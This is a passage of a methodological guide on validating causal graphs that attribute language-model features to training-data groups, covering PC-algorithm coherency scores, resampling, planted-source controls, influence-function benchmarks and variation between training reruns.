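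The score can also reveal problems in graphs that never had a conflicting arrow. On a well-known table of six properties of 392 cars, PC reports no conflicts, but the score is 0.917. A score below 1 means that either a test gave a wrong answer or no graph of the assumed kind fits the data, for instance because of a hidden common cause.

To tell a sample-size problem from effects that cancel out, Faltenbacher and colleagues suggest recomputing the score on more and more of the table's rows. In one simulation with a sample-size problem, the score rose from 0.70 with 50 rows to 0.97 with 1,000 and 1 with 10,000. In another, where effects cancelled out, it stayed near 0.88 from 100 rows to 10,000. With only a few hundred training runs, a plateau may be hard to distinguish from a slow rise. A researcher can also simulate data from random graphs with about as many links as her own, to see what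 scores are normal when every assumption holds.

### Wrong graphs that show no warning sign

A perfect score doesn't mean the graph is right. Faltenbacher and colleagues give the example of a weak chain:

X = e1

Y = 0.2 · X + e2

Z = 0.2 · Y + e3

The correlation between X and Z is only 0.039, so PC usually misses it, deletes their link without holding Y fixed, and returns X → Y ← Z. This graph is consistent with every test PC ran, so its score is 1. The paper reports that this happens in most simulations even with 10,000 rows, which is hard to reconcile with the standard formulas. By those formulas, Fisher's test at a significance level of 0.05 should miss the correlation about 76% of the time with 1,000 rows but only about 3% with 10,000.

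The running example can fail in the same way. In about 12% of the 100-run experiments, PC returns D1 → F1 ← F2 with D2 unconnected, and all eight of its tests are consistent with that incorrect graph. The conservative version also tests whether code and F2 are independent with F1 held fixed, which would reveal the error in more than 90% of these cases.

When effects cancel exactly, even running the tests PC skipped may not help. In the earlier cancellation example, all six possible independence tests agree with PC's wrong graph. Faltenbacher and colleagues show that if the table includes one more variable on the indirect path, PC's results contradict its graph. Measuring more steps between code and a feature may therefore reveal a cancellation that tests on a smaller table can't detect.

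Hidden common causes can also go undetected. If each pair of three features shares its own hidden cause, the PC algorithm links every pair. The resulting graph implies no independences, so no conditional-independence test can contradict it.

### Choosing which skipped tests to run

Running every skipped test and counting how many agree with the graph would be misleading. Faller and Janzing (2025) point out in *On Different Notions of Redundancy in Conditional-Independence-Based Discovery of Graphical Models* that the laws of probability already fix some of the results, regardless of the graph.

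Suppose code strengthens F1 and legal text has no effect on it, but F1 and legal text happen to correlate in these runs. Because code and legal text are unrelated, holding code fixed can't remove this correlation, so a second test that does so will very probably find the same false dependence as the first. In Faller and Janzing's version of the example, the true graph agrees with four of the six possible tests, and a wrong graph agrees with five.

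The useful tests are those whose results follow from the graph but not from the earlier results. Two kinds are easy to find:

- If the graph contains a collider, its two causes should become dependent when the collider is held fixed.
- If the graph connects two variables only through others, they should still be dependent when nothing on the path is held fixed and the path has no collider.

The second kind of check works best on short paths, since dependence weakens with each step. Both kinds can miss errors. Both also rely on faithfulness, so a failed check may mean that the graph is wrong or that effects cancel out in a correct graph.

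### Resampling the runs and changing the significance level

The researcher can also draw 100 runs from her 100 with replacement, rerun PC, and repeat this many times to see how often each arrow appears. If she trained several seeds on each mixture, she should resample whole mixtures rather than individual runs. Colombo and Maathuis did something similar with 100 resamples of the yeast data, and combining this with PC-stable gave their best predictions of the deletion experiments.

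Resampling shows how much the graph depends on which runs she happened to get, so an arrow that appears in 90% of resamples doesn't have a 90% chance of being right. Resampling doesn't help when faithfulness fails. In the cancellation example with 1,000 runs, PC would return the same wrong graph in about 93% of resamples on average.

Errors in different tests can also be correlated. Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler (2025), in *Meta-Dependence in Conditional Independence Testing*, study how a chance fluctuation can push several tests towards independence at once. In the chain D1 → F1 → F2, a sample that understates the effect of code (D1) on F1 also tends to understate the correlation between code and F2. In other models, the fluctuation that weakens one dependence strengthens another. Mazaheri and colleagues suggest recording which independences appear together across subsamples. If two links always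 vanish in the same resamples, the researcher should count them as a single uncertainty.

She should also vary the significance level, because it controls how many links PC keeps. In the running example with 100 runs, PC has a 21% chance of deleting the link between code and F2 too early at α = 0.1, and an 80% chance at α = 0.001. An arrow between the features that changes direction over this range is too uncertain to report. She should choose one level in advance and show the results at the other levels beside it, because picking the level that gives the most plausible graph would undermine the check.

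### Planting a source

None of these checks compares the graph with a known answer, but the researcher can create one by inventing a feature that only one data group could teach. She might make up a pair of bracket symbols that appear nowhere else, write documents that use them correctly, and call these documents D3. F3 is the accuracy of a probe for whether the current word is inside the new brackets. She adds a control group, D4, which has the same documents with the symbols in random positions, and varies both groups at random along with the others. The graph should have an arrow from D3 to F3 and none from D4 to F3.

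D4 is a demanding control because it contains the same symbols and vocabulary as D3, so a method that relies on resemblance would probably attribute F3 to D4. She should still train a few models without D3 to check that F3 disappears, in case models can also learn it from D4 or ordinary brackets.

Testing with only a few planted groups gives a rough estimate of the error rate. Seven hits out of ten are compatible with a true hit rate from 35% to 93%. If 20 control groups produce no false alarms, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14%.

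She can check for one kind of false alarm without training any more models. She redraws a column as in the conditional randomisation test, adds it to the table as if it were another data group, reruns PC, and repeats this a thousand times. PC should link the fake group to a given feature in no more than about 1% of trials at α = 0.01. A higher rate suggests a fault in the analysis. For example, with 20 mixtures and five seeds each, a Fisher test that treats the 100 runs as independent would link a fake group to F2 about 5% of the time. But this check can't show whether PC would wrongly link a real but irrelevant group to a feature, because no model trained on the fake group.

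Planted sources are also easier to find than natural ones. D3 is the only source of F3, while brackets occur in code, contracts and many other kinds of text. If the method fails on D3, she has little reason to trust it on D1. If it succeeds, she can make the task harder by using less of D3 or by splitting it into two groups that teach the same symbols.

### Influence functions tested on filtered data

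Nobody seems to have published a planted-source test of PC on learned features. The closest experiment concerns influence functions. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2-type models with and without every sentence they could find that had a chosen property. If only the model trained with those sentences handled the property correctly, they tested whether influence functions could identify the sentences as the source.

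The properties were four grammatical patterns and a large set of facts, such as which country a city is the capital of. The training sets ranged from 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. One pattern concerned words such as "anymore", which normally need a negation. In the largest model, removing sentences with this pattern lowered accuracy from 86% to 54%, where guessing gives 50%. Removing the sentences that support a fact lowered accuracy only from 20.5% to 17.3% on facts that the Wikipedia training data supported, which suggests that the model learned many of these facts from other sentences.

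For each test sentence, the researchers compared a correct version with an incorrect one, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". They ranked training sentences by how much more each one influenced the correct version than the incorrect one. The table shows the share of the ten highest-ranked sentences that had the target property, for the best of three influence methods on models trained with about 5 billion tokens.

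| Property | Share with the property |
|---|---|
| "There are" with quantifiers | up to 86% |
| Word order in questions | up to 51% |
| Words that need a negation | up to 51% |
| Reflexives such as "himself" | up to 30% |
| Facts, general corpus | up to 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | up to 26% |

K-FAC, a simpler form of EK-FAC, did best on grammar, while TrackStar, the gradient-based method of Chang and colleagues, did best on facts. Plain gradient similarity did worst throughout.

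A sentence without the property may still be a correct attribution. Many such sentences were related, such as "the boy hurt his knee" for reflexives, and the model may well have learned from them. For the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top ten sentences for a fact mentioned only one of its two entities, and 19% mentioned both.

A method can find all the planted sentences in this kind of test without measuring influence. BM25, which ranks sentences by shared words and never uses the model, scored 100% on reflexives and matched the best influence method on word order in questions. The researcher's control group D4 should make it harder for word search to score this well.

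Sindlinger and colleagues used a single seed, so some of the differences between paired models may be noise. On word order in questions, accuracy fell from 58.7% to 44.5%. If the two models' answers were independent, the first would be right and the second wrong on about 33% of test pairs, more than twice the net fall of 14 points. The models shared their starting weights and most of their data, so their answers probably agreed more often than if they were independent, but some test pairs may still have passed the filter by chance.

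### Predicting new training runs

The most direct check is to change the data group linked to the feature, train new models, and compare the feature's actual change with the predicted one. The researcher should write down the prediction first and leave the new runs out of the original analysis.

In the running example, a regression on 100 runs predicts that lowering code by two units will lower F2 by 0.6. Suppose she trains 50 models at each of two amounts of code, two units apart, with legal text fixed. The predicted and observed differences would each have a 95% margin of about 0.44 either way. Combined, these margins allow a gap of about 0.62 between prediction and observation, so almost any fall between zero and 1.2 would be compatible with the prediction. A more precise test needs both a better initial estimate and more new runs.

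Testing many data groups one at a time would take too many runs. The usual alternative is the linear datamodeling score from the previous section. For new random subsets S₁ to S_B, with predicted feature strengths F̂ and observed strengths F, it is

$$\text{LDS} = \text{Spearman}_b\big(\hat F(S_b),\, F(S_b)\big)$$

Variation between seeds can limit this score to far below 1. In the running example, the amounts of code and legal text contribute only 0.25 to F2's total variance of 1.5, so someone who knew both effects exactly would score about 0.39. Averaging five seeds for each subset would raise this to about 0.69. A published score of 0.36 could therefore be close to the highest possible score or far below it.

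The number of subsets also matters, since with 30 subsets and one feature, the standard error is nearly 0.2. Min and colleagues retrained on 30 fixed subsets with three seeds to check whether their method's lead was due to luck. On one set of science questions, their method scored 0.414 ± 0.046 and the best competitor scored 0.235 ± 0.041, a lead well outside the variation between seeds.

A good score supports the predictions as a whole, but is weak evidence for any single arrow. Suppose 19 of 20 data groups strengthen a feature equally and the twentieth has no effect. If a method wrongly gives the twentieth the same effect as the rest, its predictions still correlate at 0.975 with the true expected values. The score also doesn't depend on scale, so doubling every prediction leaves it unchanged.

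The score also can't distinguish direct from indirect effects, and neither can regression. To test an arrow from F1 to F2, a researcher has to strengthen F1 in another way. If F2 doesn't respond, the arrow is wrong, unless the change also affects F2 by another route that cancels F1's effect.

### Effects no larger than the difference between reruns

Before attributing a change in a feature to the training data, a researcher has to know how much the feature would change if the model were retrained on the same data. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) measured this for fine-tuning in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, for 29 steps on examples of calling software functions, and repeated the training with different seeds. For each model, they listed the 10,000 pairs of autoencoder units, one in layer 14 and one in layer 22,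 that were most strongly active together on 500 texts. They defined the distance between two models as the number of pairs on only one of their lists, divided by the number of distinct pairs on the two lists combined.

| Training method | Original to fine-tuned | Between reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating example answers | 0.057–0.061 | 0.034–0.038 |
| Learning from preferred and rejected answers, 29 steps | 0.032–0.036 | 0.030–0.033 |
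| Light reinforcement learning | 0.034–0.039 | 0.035–0.039 |

Imitation training changed the model clearly more than a rerun would. But two reruns were more than half as far apart as the original and fine-tuned models, so many of the changes in any one model might not recur. Reinforcement learning had no detectable effect on this measure, although the model got better at its task. The measure may be too crude or miss the relevant features.

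With few reruns, even a huge effect gives limited statistical evidence. If fine-tuning did nothing beyond what a rerun does, the original model would be like one more rerun, and each of the *k* + 1 models would be equally likely to differ most from the rest, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/(*k* + 1). Four reruns give 0.2 at best, and reaching 0.05 takes 19. Chen and colleagues later trained 20 models by imitation, and all of them were further from the original than any two were from each other.

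Comparing two kinds of training takes fewer runs. With *n*₁ runs of one kind and *n*₂ of the other, the probability that their results don't overlap by chance is at most

$$\frac{2\,n_1!\,n_2!}{(n_1+n_2)!}$$

If the researcher trains five models with code and five without, and F1 is stronger in every model of one group than in any model of the other, the p-value is 1/126, or about 0.008. With four models in each group, it is 1/35, or about 0.029.

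The measurement can also vary. Recomputing the lists on a different type of graphics chip changed the distance by about as much as a rerun. Chen and colleagues first found that the effect of learning from preferences grew with more training steps, but when they redid every measurement on one type of chip, the pattern disappeared and they withdrew the finding. A researcher comparing models should therefore measure them all on the same hardware and software.

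### What a published attribution should report

A reader can apply most of these checks without training anything if the publication includes:

- the full table of runs, with mixtures, seeds, failed runs and the rule for discarding any;
- how the researchers measured each feature, how noisy the measurement is, and on what hardware they made it;
- the independence test, the significance level, the version of PC and any arrows ruled out in advance;
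- how often each arrow survived changes in column order, significance level and the sample of runs;
- every conflicting or ambiguous arrow, the coherency score and the results of the skipped tests;
- hits and false alarms on planted and control groups, with the number of each;
- predictions made before new training, the observed changes in the same units, and the variation between reruns.
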